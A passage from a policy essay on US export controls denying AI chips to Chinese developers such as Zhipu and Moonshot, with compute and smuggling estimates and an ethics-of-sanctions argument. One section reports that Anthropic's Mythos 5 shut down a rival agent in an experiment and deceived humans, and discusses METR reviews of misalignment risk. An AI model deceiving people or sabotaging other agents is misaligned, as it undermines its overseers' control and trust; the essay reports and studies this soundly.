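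A government can achieve one of these aims without the others. A developer that loses half its chips may finish its next model late but still supply it to an army or publish it without working safeguards.

### How much compute China has

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they would probably have bought fewer chips even without export controls.

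The United States now considers sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case, but China itself has blocked the imports to protect its own chip industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

Huawei is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its 2026 output is equivalent to about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, while Nvidia's is equivalent to 23 million. Huawei's main difficulty is getting enough fast memory. Epoch AI expects it to use up its stockpile of foreign memory in 2026, and thinks that with Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank,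 makes very generous assumptions about Huawei's production and still projects that the computing power it produces will fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

Even a small share of Nvidia's output can be a lot of compute. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, but if its chips worked together as well as Scher and colleagues assume Nvidia's do, Horinger could do the arithmetic behind DeepSeek's R1 in less than a day.

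Smuggling has added a good deal more. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total by the end of 2025 at about 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's compute, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers made this estimate in two ways:

- They added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists had reported as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false reports and for smuggling that nobody had noticed. This gave about 530,000.
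- They multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by what each was likely to sell, and allowed for chips that did not pass through such sellers. This gave about 700,000.

About nine-tenths of the reported total comes from the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases. The Megaspeed figure rests on a gap between the number of chips it imported and the number Nvidia found in its data centres, which does not prove that the missing chips went to China. The researchers also had to guess what share of smuggling is detected, and used a range of 10% to 80%.

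CNAS (2025), another American think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, close to Epoch AI's figure for that year. Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. None of these estimates includes chips that Chinese developers rented abroad, a practice that was generally legal at the time.

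### Zhipu after its listing

Zhipu claimed in January 2025 that its export-control listing would make little difference. It had raised 3 billion yuan the year before and was worth over 20 billion yuan ($2.7 billion), Zhang reported. A year later it sold shares in Hong Kong at a price that valued it at $6.7 billion, according to Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). The sale raised $558 million and made Zhipu the first of China's leading AI start-ups to go public, according to eWEEK's *Zhipu Leads China’s ‘AI Tigers’ With Hong Kong IPO* (2026). Zhipu had lost about $325 million in the first half of 2025 on revenue of $26 million, but investors evidently did not think the export-control listing would ruin it.

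Zhipu also kept releasing models. GLM-4.5, released in July 2025, could run on eight Nvidia H20s, chips designed to comply with American controls. Zhipu's chief executive said the company had enough computing power for the time being and did not need to buy more H20s (ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Η Κίνα λανσάρει νέο μοντέλο Al με χαμηλότερο κόστος από το DeepSeek* (2025), in Greek). The next month, Zhipu announced that its models also worked on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Verdict's *Z.ai enhances AI models for Huawei chips*.

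By 2026 Zhipu was serving GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, entirely from a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips, at a cost per word comparable to that of Nvidia chips (Global Times' *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.3-Flash model, powered by 100,000 domestically made chips*). But answering users' questions is easier on weak chips than training a large model, which requires many thousands of chips to work together reliably for weeks.

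Zhipu has run into trouble with training. It planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed the date. The model has about 3 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report, quotes a source who blamed the delay partly on American developers' improved safeguards against distillation. The source added that the new American rule on overseas data centres could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

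The rule took effect on 19 November, so it can't explain much of the delay before then. The further delay is only a forecast, but it suggests Zhipu still depends partly on chips abroad to train its largest models.

Meanwhile, on 23 November, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. Zhipu says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion, but published no supporting test results at launch. GLM-5.4 also tends to reason at great length. Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* reports that it took 431 minutes in one early test, compared with 109 for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If Zhipu's claim is right, a developer can make up for some missing compute in training, but may need more compute each time someone uses the model.

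### Moonshot and DeepSeek

BIS is not publicly known to have listed Moonshot, but Moonshot looks more exposed than Zhipu because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers. In July 2026 the White House said Moonshot had used Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips through a facility in Thailand, according to UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought access to Nvidia Blackwell chips in Europe*.

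Moonshot was short of compute even before the November rule. After releasing Kimi K3 in July, it temporarily stopped taking new subscribers so it could keep serving existing ones. In August it signed contracts to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. The contracts valued each server at 13.5 million yuan, about 350% above the going rate in the United States (The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*). This suggests the controls had made advanced chips very expensive for Moonshot but still obtainable.

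The November rule then led Moonshot to give up a much larger deal, a $150 million contract for B300 chips in Indonesia. It had agreed to pay about half in advance instead of the usual 15%, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). Moonshot has been looking for clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe, but the rule also covers European data centres, and clusters that size are far above its threshold.

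Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person who knows its operations told Reuters that the six months between releases could become a year or longer if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing power, and that K4 might not appear until the middle of 2027. Computing capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall. The delay would be substantial, but this is one anonymous person's estimate of the worst case, and BIS may still grant some of the licences.

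DeepSeek has never been listed either. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) points out that DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia had designed to satisfy an earlier version of the controls. DeepSeek put V3's training cost at less than $6 million, but some analysts estimate that the company has spent more than $500 million on hardware over the years, so its success is not good evidence that a developer can do without chips.

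DeepSeek and Zhipu have been working with Huawei to build systems around its chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, thinks it will be clear in 2027 whether such systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Meituan, better known for food delivery, may already be an example. It claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, from Tech Buzz China, tries to check that claim.

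### What did listing itself change?

Country-wide rules had cut all three developers off from the best Nvidia chips before BIS listed Zhipu. The two causes that Reuters' source gave for the delay of GLM-5.5 are also unrelated to the Entity List. American developers try to stop anyone from distilling their models, and the November rule applies to any company headquartered in China. Listing may not have pushed Zhipu towards Huawei either, since DeepSeek also moved towards Huawei without being listed.

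Listing therefore seems to have had little separate effect on Zhipu. But a comparison of three companies is weak evidence, because they differ in funding, methods and staff, and Zhipu might have grown even faster if BIS had not listed it.

Most studies of listing concern the American side. *Securing Technological Leadership*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, examines American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers stopped selling to those customers, as the government intended, but struggled to find new ones at home or in friendly countries. Their combined market value fell by $130 billion, and their profitability and employment also fell. The fall in market value reflects investors' expectations and does not measure lost sales.

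The same research found that suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers who were not on any list, and less likely to take on new ones, because they feared the goods would end up with a restricted firm (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Have Real Costs for U.S. Companies, Report Finds*). If Zhipu's listing made suppliers wary of DeepSeek as well, the comparison between the two companies would understate how effective listing was.

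According to the same summary, the controls had only a limited impact on Chinese companies. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025), a study of patents, found something similar. It compares the change in fields the United States had restricted with the change in fields it had not (a difference-in-differences design). American patent applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in the restricted fields, relative to the others. Applications in China by Chinese inventors did not fall significantly. However, patents are a rough measure of progress, and neither study is about developers of large AI models.

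### How long a delay does denial buy?

A simple calculation gives a rough idea. Suppose a certain model takes an amount of compute C to train today, and denial leaves the developer with only C/k. If better methods cut the compute required g-fold each year, then after t years the model takes C/gᵗ. The developer can train it once this has fallen to C/k, so the delay in years is

t = ln(k) / ln(g).

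With a tenth of the compute (k = 10) and a threefold improvement each year (g = 3), the delay is 2.1 years.

The estimate Scher and colleagues cite, a fall of two-thirds a year, makes g equal to 3. It dates from 2025 at the latest, so the table also shows a slower and a faster rate. Plausible values of k vary even more. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 if it sold China no AI chips and nobody smuggled any, but less than four times as much if Nvidia could sell China its B30A chip. The shares of compute since 2022 give a ratio of about 7.

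| Compute is divided by | Delay if g = 2 | Delay if g = 3 | Delay if g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (B30A sales allowed) | 2.0 years | 1.3 years | 0.9 years |
| 7 (shares since 2022) | 2.8 years | 1.8 years | 1.2 years |
| 10 (illustration) | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1.4 years |
| 31 (full ban, no smuggling) | 5.0 years | 3.1 years | 2.1 years |

These delays are probably overestimates, because the formula assumes the developer never gets any more chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the developer's supply grew at that rate but stayed at a tenth of what it would otherwise have been, the delay would be ln(10)/ln(3 × 2.5), or 1.1 years.

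This is closer to the eight-month gap that CAISI found between DeepSeek's V4 Pro and the best American models. Under the same assumptions, that gap corresponds to a k of just under 4. But DeepSeek might have trailed OpenAI even without controls, so the controls may account for only part of the gap.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much smuggling helps China. If smuggled chips make up a third of China's compute, they have increased it by half, which is equivalent to about two to four months of progress. Stopping all smuggling would therefore help the United States, but much less than one might expect from the number of chips.

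The calculation omits several other factors. A developer that distils a stronger model needs less compute than one that trains without such help. Developers also need chips to serve customers and test new ideas, so denying them chips may slow their discovery of better methods and lower g. But a shortage can also push researchers to use compute more efficiently. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards compressing models and running them efficiently.

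The formula gives the time until a developer reaches a fixed level of ability, by which point the leading developers will have advanced further. That delay may satisfy a government that wants to keep a rival behind, but it only postpones the danger for a government that fears one particular ability, such as help with making a virus.

### Keeping AI from an army

An army needs far fewer chips to use a model than a developer needs to train one. Cutting off compute now is too late to keep GLM-5.3 from soldiers, because anyone can download the model and run it in as little as 217 gigabytes of memory, which a few AI chips provide.

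Small orders are also hard to catch. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. The chips were part of much larger contracts and came through companies without the proper credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. Fifty-six chips are too few to train a leading model but enough for a laboratory to adapt an existing one to military work.

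Denying compute may still limit what an army can do on a large scale. Analysing video from thousands of drones takes a great deal of compute, and if Chinese developers are eight months behind, the models they can offer their armed forces are roughly eight months behind too. Outsiders cannot judge from published evidence how much this has held back China's military. The C4ADS findings show that some chips get through, but not how many more the institutes would have bought without the controls.

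Listing Zhipu could contribute even less to this aim, because it does not restrict what Zhipu supplies to the army.

### Has denial made developers more careful?

Cutting off compute could make AI safer by delaying dangerous abilities or by changing how developers behave. Zhipu's progress in hacking casts doubt on whether it delays dangerous abilities much. On CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 83.8, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Zhipu announced the model on 14 August 2026, about two months after Anthropic released Fable 5, and published the weights on 28 August. GLM-5.3 was still behind at turning vulnerabilities into working attacks, though its score on one test of this was 54.4, up from 24.4 for the previous version.

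Zhipu achieved these gains by giving GLM-5.2 much more post-training, the later stage in which a developer improves a model's performance at particular tasks. It did not train a new base model. Post-training also takes compute, but restrictions on large clusters mainly affect the earlier stage, pretraining. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by VOA, expects limits on overseas computing power to mainly affect large pretraining runs, and measures against distillation to affect post-training sooner. If some dangerous abilities come mostly from post-training, denying compute is a poor way to delay them.

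Zhipu did take some care with GLM-5.3. It held the weights back for two weeks because the model's hacking ability had grown faster than expected, and used the time for further safety work. It found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects and set up a public ledger to track their disclosure, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. The model's licence requires a safety review for hosting companies with revenue above $10 billion. These precautions do little to stop criminals, who can download the weights, retrain the model to remove its safeguards and ignore the licence.

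It is hard to credit the listing for Zhipu's change in practice, which came about 19 months after BIS listed the company and which Zhipu attributed to the model's abilities. The listing also gave Zhipu little incentive to be careful, because BIS had imposed it over military ties. Zhipu was more careful than Moonshot, which was not listed and released Kimi K3 with safeguards that failed official tests, but a comparison of two companies can't show that the listing caused the difference.

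The evidence on openness is better, though it is about the controls in general. Jin and colleagues counted how often developers copied public code projects for language models to work on them. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. The difference was largest around export controls on advanced chips. This fits the idea that developers who fear losing access to foreign technology prefer software they can run and change themselves.

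The study shows an association, and other causes are possible. China's government was encouraging open-source software well before the chip controls, and open models also help new companies win users. Zhipu and Moonshot both became more open over this period, although only Zhipu was listed. If the controls encouraged open release, they made one safety problem worse, because nobody can recall published weights.

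More recently Zhipu has moved in the other direction, releasing GLM-5.4 only to paying subscribers. It has promised to publish the weights once it finishes its safety work, but has given no date. Xataka suspects a commercial motive, since Zhipu is now well known enough to charge for its best model. Zhipu also loses hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which gives it reason to charge. The restricted release is therefore weak evidence of greater caution, and there is no sign that the listing contributed to it.

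Zhipu would not confirm who made the 100,000 chips behind GLM-5.3-Flash, which is understandable after BIS warned that using Huawei's advanced chips might break American rules. But it wrote openly about GLM-5.3's hacking ability in the document it published with the model. Its secrecy about suppliers makes it harder for outsiders to estimate how much compute it has, but this threatens safety less directly than hiding dangerous abilities would.

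Listing a developer might also discourage joint safety work. When BIS listed Zhipu, MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted that the move would damage business confidence and international cooperation. In a statement reproduced by Geopolitechs, Zhipu promised to keep taking part in global AI development and to follow "the highest safety standards". Neither statement is evidence of what happened after the listing.

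The Entity List could, however, make it harder for American laboratories to share safety tools with Zhipu. It does not forbid Americans to talk to Zhipu, but its licence requirement covers software and technology as well as chips. An American laboratory could freely send Zhipu a published paper on testing models for dangerous abilities. It might need a licence to share an unpublished testing tool, and BIS would probably refuse one.

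## When is it justified to deny a developer compute?

A government is justified in denying a developer compute if it has good evidence that the developer would otherwise contribute to serious harm, if the denial would make that harm less likely, and if no milder measure would work as well. The developer need not have done anything wrong. A government that treats the developer as guilty takes on a heavier burden of proof, and officials often use words that imply guilt without accepting that burden.

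### Are AI chips like enriched uranium?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a strong case for denial. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded Scale AI. They want governments to treat advanced AI chips the way they treat enriched uranium. A terrorist group cannot build a nuclear bomb without fissile material, however much physics its members know, and the authors credit export controls with helping to keep such catastrophes rare.

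Under the plan, a seller would need a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any intended transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. New firmware, the software built into a chip, would let the chip estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres and switch itself off in the wrong country.

The argument needs five premises:

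- Capable AI could help a dangerous actor cause a catastrophe, for instance by designing a virus or attacking a power grid.
- The actor needs a lot of compute to get such AI.
- Governments can track chips and withhold them.
- Governments can tell who the dangerous actors are.
- Withholding the chips does less harm than it prevents.

There is already some evidence that AI helps attackers. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a 2025 espionage campaign in which a state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. The AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but it broke into only a few of the targets, relied on familiar weaknesses and sometimes invented results. Causing a catastrophe would take much more than this, though models have improved a lot since then.

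Compute is less closely linked to danger than uranium is. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite a correlation of over 95% between training compute and a model's performance on standard benchmarks, but these benchmarks measure general ability rather than danger. The amount of uranium in a bomb also stays roughly the same from year to year, whereas Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects any given AI ability to become about ten times cheaper within a year. A group that downloads a finished model needs only enough chips to run it. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as good as an expert virologist. Without such a ban, controlling chips would do little to stop terrorists.

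Governments can track chips fairly well, although smugglers have supplied perhaps a third of China's compute. New firmware would reduce smuggling but not end it.

The argument for controlling AI chips like uranium is much harder to apply to the developers that governments have listed. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses "rogue actors" to mean terrorists and small pariah states, and Zhipu is neither. For rival superpowers, the paper mainly recommends deterrence, in which each side threatens to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. It also suggests urging China to guard its own chips, much as the United States helped Russia secure its uranium after the Soviet collapse. The paper supports export controls and describes smuggling to China as a problem. But using the uranium argument against Zhipu also requires showing that Zhipu would put dangerous abilities into terrorists'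 hands or lose control of its models.

The comparison also understates the harm done by denying compute. Inspectors can distinguish reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring how enriched the uranium is, but the same AI chip can train a model that finds tumours or one that designs poisons. The paper proposes chips that need permission to switch between training models and running them, but this would not reveal what a training run was for.

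### Precaution and punishment

A health officer may quarantine a traveller who might be carrying a dangerous disease. The officer needs evidence that the traveller could infect others, but does not have to accuse her of anything, and must let her go once the danger has passed. A judge needs proof that a man committed a crime to send him to prison, whether or not he would commit another.

A government that withholds chips as a precaution, like a health officer who orders a quarantine, may be restricting someone who has done nothing wrong. The developer therefore has a strong claim to the mildest restriction that works and to have it lifted promptly. If the government wants to punish the developer, it needs proof of wrongdoing, and the penalty should fit the offence.

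The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Economic Sanctions* explains that theorists who apply just war rules to sanctions reject punishment as a reason for them, and also reject prevention unless an attack is imminent. This seems too strict for chips, because refusing to sell something is very different from bombing someone, and a government that waited until an attack was imminent would be too late to affect the AI model used in it.

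Other theorists treat sanctions as a way to enforce international law. They accept sanctions as punishment, but only when an impartial authority imposes them, and a state in dispute with a foreign company is hardly impartial. A single state can therefore reasonably claim a right to take precautions against a foreign developer, but its case for punishing one is weak.

Calling a developer "unsafe" makes it easy to turn a precaution into a punishment. Suppose officials have reasonable cause to think that a developer might help a rival's army. That evidence could support a precaution at most, such as restricting the developer's access to chips. But the officials announce the restriction in words that imply wrongdoing, as Jeffrey Kessler of BIS did when he spoke of "malign purposes". Suppliers then treat the developer as an offender and avoid it even where trade is legal. Because its losses look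 deserved, fewer people ask whether they are necessary, and lifting the restriction would look like a pardon.

A developer that knowingly bought smuggled chips may have broken American law, but officials would be wrong to treat this as proof that its next model will be dangerous. The purchase may still be relevant, because a company that lied about its chips might also lie about its safety tests. A government can reasonably treat the lie as evidence of how the company will behave without trying to punish the company for it.

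One way to tell why a government is denying a developer compute is to ask what would make it stop. If the developer removed the danger and officials still refused it chips, they would be punishing it, though they might not admit this. The political scientist Kim Richard Nossal argues that governments sometimes use sanctions simply to hurt a target that has displeased them, but seldom say so because they would look vindictive.

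### What the ethics of sanctions requires

Much of the philosophical debate about sanctions grew out of those on Iraq in the 1990s. Gordon, in *Economic Sanctions, Just War Doctrine, and the "Fearful Spectacle of the Civilian Dead"*, cites an estimate that the Iraq sanctions had killed 237,000 children under five, although later surveys cast serious doubt on death tolls of this size. She compares sanctions to a siege, in which the very young, the old and the sick suffer before the army does. In another 1999 article, *A Peaceful, Silent, Deadly Remedy*, she argues that sanctions fail the tests of just war theory, duty-based ethics and utilitarianism.

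George Lopez replied in *More Ethical than Not* (1999) that the failures of sanctions came from poor design and execution, and did not show that sanctions were wrong in themselves. Pattison argues in *The Morality of Sanctions* (2015) that sanctions can be better than either war or doing nothing, partly because they may spread unavoidable harm more fairly.

Refusing chips to one company does not starve anyone, so the comparison with a siege is weak. But a government must still justify deliberately damaging someone's business, and the debate suggests seven conditions it should meet.

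The government needs a legitimate aim, such as protecting people from attack. The developer's staff and customers will bear losses, and helping the government's own companies sell more does not justify them.

A government also needs evidence about the specific developer to justify denying it compute. Gordon objected to punishing Iraq for merely possessing the means to make chemical weapons, because any country that produces medicines or pesticides has them too. Similarly, any developer with enough chips could train a dangerous model, so a government that counted that ability as evidence could deny chips to anyone.

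The strength of evidence needed to deny a developer compute depends on the size of the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere. They want a similarly low tolerance for the risk of losing control of AI. Even a probability that small can matter, because with eight billion people alive, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 24,000 expected deaths. But nobody can measure such a small probability for a model that does not yet exist. If officials could cite a larger hypothetical catastrophe in place of missing evidence, they could always justify denying chips.

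Two more conditions are necessity and proportion. In an interview for Ethics & International Affairs' *The Alternatives to War* (2018), Pattison reduces them to whether the measure is better than doing nothing and whether it is better than some other measure. Without these conditions, a government could impose a loss that it could easily have avoided, or do more harm than it prevents.

To judge whether denial is proportionate, the government must weigh the lives it would be expected to save against what it would sacrifice, such as useful medical models. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a developer's next model will enable an attack that kills a million people, which amounts to 100 expected deaths. If denial reduces that chance by a tenth, it saves ten lives in expectation, and if it halves the chance, it saves fifty. How much denial reduces the probability of the attack therefore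 matters just as much as how terrible the attack would be, though officials tend to talk about the latter.

Care for bystanders is a separate condition, because a measure could save more people than it harms and still treat some people unfairly. The developer's users, for example, have no say in what it builds. Targeting helps protect bystanders. *Economic sanctions and just war theory* (2024) concludes that narrow sanctions on particular people or goods can be proportionate and can also meet the condition of discrimination, which requires sparing the innocent.

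The same paper finds too little evidence to judge whether narrow sanctions succeed. This matters because a denial that fails hurts people without achieving anything. The most comprehensive study of sanctions put their success rate at about a third, and other researchers think that is too high. *Political effectiveness, negative externalities, and the ethics of economic sanctions* adds that targeted sanctions often fail too. But these figures are mostly about persuading governments to change their policies. Withholding chips can also work by taking away the means to train a model, even if the developer never changes its mind.

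The philosopher Noam Zohar argues that a state becomes an accomplice if it sells weapons that it suspects the buyer will use to violate human rights. On this "clean hands" view, the seller has to justify the sale, even if the buyer could get the weapons elsewhere. Critics reply that suspicion is not enough to make someone an accomplice, and that many goods, such as oil, serve both armies and ordinary households. AI chips also have both military and civilian uses, so the argument works best when the seller knows what the chips are for.

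Finally, the developer must be able to regain access. Denying compute as a precaution is justified only while the danger lasts, and a permanent restriction gives the developer no incentive to become safer. The government should therefore tell the developer what to change and set a date to review the restriction.

### Is compute a poor measure of danger?

Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that American officials have come to treat the compute behind a model as a measure of its threat. They point out that Ukraine's armed forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, running on Nvidia Jetson Orin computers that are roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. They also describe Zhousidun, a Chinese-made dataset for training a model to find the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Limits on large clusters would not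 stop either kind of system.

A compute threshold also catches harmless developers, such as a company that models the weather on an enormous cluster. It can miss dangerous systems too, since researchers have shown that a modest drug-discovery system can propose thousands of potentially lethal chemicals. Gupta and Reddie would rather test systems' abilities in areas such as chemical weapons and hacking, and update export controls when the results show that dangerous abilities need less hardware than before.

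These are good objections to using compute as evidence that a developer is dangerous. They are weaker objections to denying compute, because a government could use tests to decide which developers are dangerous and then withhold chips from them. Gupta and Reddie do not claim that compute is irrelevant, but their examples show that denial will sometimes fail, since a company that builds small targeting models hardly needs the withheld chips.

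One proposed standard counts a system as weaponised if it can find and exploit previously unknown software flaws, whatever its developer intended. OpenAI's models did this in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face. If the United States denied chips to every developer of a system that meets this standard, it would have to deny them to some of its own developers.

### Can safety be a cover for rivalry?

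A government may claim to fear a developer's AI when it mainly wants its own companies to win. Gupta and Reddie think American policy tends toward this because officials never defined the harm they wanted to prevent. When the Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, it cited burdens on industry and diplomacy and hardly discussed weapons. In December 2025 the administration approved sales of H200-class chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue, terms on which a government would be unlikely to sell enriched uranium to a rival.

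A mixed motive does not make a denial wrong. If a developer is about to help someone make a virus, withholding chips protects people even if an official is also thinking about Nvidia's competitors. Pattison gives intentions only instrumental importance, which seems right. Intentions still matter as a warning, because officials who would gain from finding a danger are more likely to find one. Outsiders can reasonably ask such officials for better evidence, and ask whether they would treat a company in a friendly country the same way.

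### What METR's reviews of Anthropic imply

States also tend to spare their own risky developers. Critics who raise this objection can cite studies by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of "very low" catastrophic risk from models that automate research. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so the concern extends beyond one company.

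In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low". ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (in Japanese) describes some of the behaviour behind the change. Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent in a controlled experiment where several AI agents competed in a shared workspace.

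METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's new report in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi's commentary on the company, includes a critic's complaint that Anthropic has dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it cannot give enough assurance about risk.

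Anthropic, a leading American developer, has not confidently ruled out misalignment in its models, and no government has limited its access to chips as a result. A foreign developer that had to rule out misalignment with confidence before buying chips could fairly point to Anthropic's case.

METR's reasoning might even support the foreign developer's case. If Anthropic's models are tolerable mainly because they are not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe on their own, the models of a developer several months behind should be at least as tolerable in this respect. The argument does not cover misuse, since a terrorist may find a weaker model with freely downloadable weights more useful than a stronger one with good safeguards.

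Pattison thinks a state with a poor human rights record may still criticise others, because someone has to uphold the norm. This defends criticism well, but denying a developer chips also deprives a competitor of something. Writers who see sanctions as law enforcement insist that like cases be treated alike. On that view, a state that spares its own unsafe companies acts unjustly, even if it is right that the foreign one is unsafe.

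The government could reply that oversight is better at home. It can require Anthropic to get a licence before supplying a model to foreigners, as it did in June 2026, and METR saw material that Anthropic had not published. This is a real difference, but Anthropic chose to cooperate with METR, and METR formed a worse view of the company's monitoring after seeing examples that the public version left out. A state that relies on better oversight at home should make that oversight compulsory.

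### Who else pays?

Denial also affects countries that have no dispute with the developer. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind the most advanced AI, and that the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Most other countries therefore have to use foreign models. When the United States restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy.

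That order concerned models, but denying chips can have a similar effect more slowly. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to protect themselves partly by using open-weight models, and many of the best come from Chinese developers. If those developers fall behind for lack of chips, a hospital in Nairobi that uses their models loses some of its protection if Washington cuts off its access to others. Gupta and Reddie complain that poorer countries experience such controls as enforced underdevelopment, while companies keep selling them surveillance systems that need far less compute.

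On the other hand, a virus would reach Nairobi too, so people there could benefit from a denial that prevented one. Pattison's concern for the fair distribution of harm suggests a compromise. A state that denies a developer chips for everyone's protection should bear a good part of the burden, for example by giving the developer's foreign users time to switch and cheap access to a replacement. This would also test how serious the state was about safety, because it would have to share the burden it imposed on others.

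### Could denial make the race more dangerous?

Ball thinks the American chip controls have worked reasonably well and may have been wise, but expects them to become less effective because they have led China to redouble its efforts to make its own chips. Once China succeeds, the United States will have nothing left to withhold. The controls have also expanded from what American officials first called a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a few products. Within about two years, officials were trying to regulate large data centres around the world because chips kept reaching China by other routes.

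A developer that expects to lose its supply of chips may also rush to train its largest model before a new rule takes effect, or save scarce chips by cutting back on safety tests. Denial could add to a state's fear of falling behind, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state with that fear might accept a serious risk of losing control of its AI.

The weight this deserves depends partly on what would have happened without the controls. China was already spending heavily on its chip industry well before 2022, so the controls did not create its ambition to build one. A delay can also be valuable if governments use it to agree on safety rules. If they only use it to extend their own lead, the denied state has a strong reason to catch up quickly. Ball's argument suggests saving denial for the worst cases, since each use gives buyers another reason to find a different supplier.

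### A supplier to a rival's army

Suppose a company called Redstart builds targeting software for an army that is threatening to invade a neighbouring country, and contracts and captured equipment prove it. A government would be justified in denying Redstart chips, because the aim is legitimate, the evidence is specific, and it is hard to think of a milder measure that would keep the government from contributing to the attack.

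Whether denial would work is less certain, because targeting software can run on small computers that are easy to get. On the clean hands view, the government is still justified in refusing to supply compute, and it would be strange if a state had to keep arming an aggressor just because someone else would.

None of this makes Redstart a criminal, since companies everywhere, including American AI developers, supply their own countries' armed forces. The government should therefore be ready to lift the restriction if Redstart ends its military work or the threat of invasion passes.

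Suppose Redstart also makes software that reads hospital scans. Reasonable people could disagree about whether to supply that business. Someone who thinks mainly of the neighbouring country would refuse Redstart all chips, because nobody can be sure what it does with them after delivery. Someone more concerned about patients would let it rent computing power in a data centre where the supplier can check the work. The case for denial is also weaker if the army belongs to a rival but threatens nobody. A state may still decline to strengthen that army, but it has less reason to expect other countries to join in.

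### A civilian firm with alarming test results

Larkspur, the imaginary Canadian developer, has only civilian customers, but its newest model has failed official tests because it could help someone make a dangerous virus and its safeguards are weak.

Preventing such an attack is a legitimate aim. But withholding chips mainly affects the next model, so the government needs some reason to expect that model to be dangerous too, such as Larkspur refusing to fix the safeguards or planning to publish the weights.

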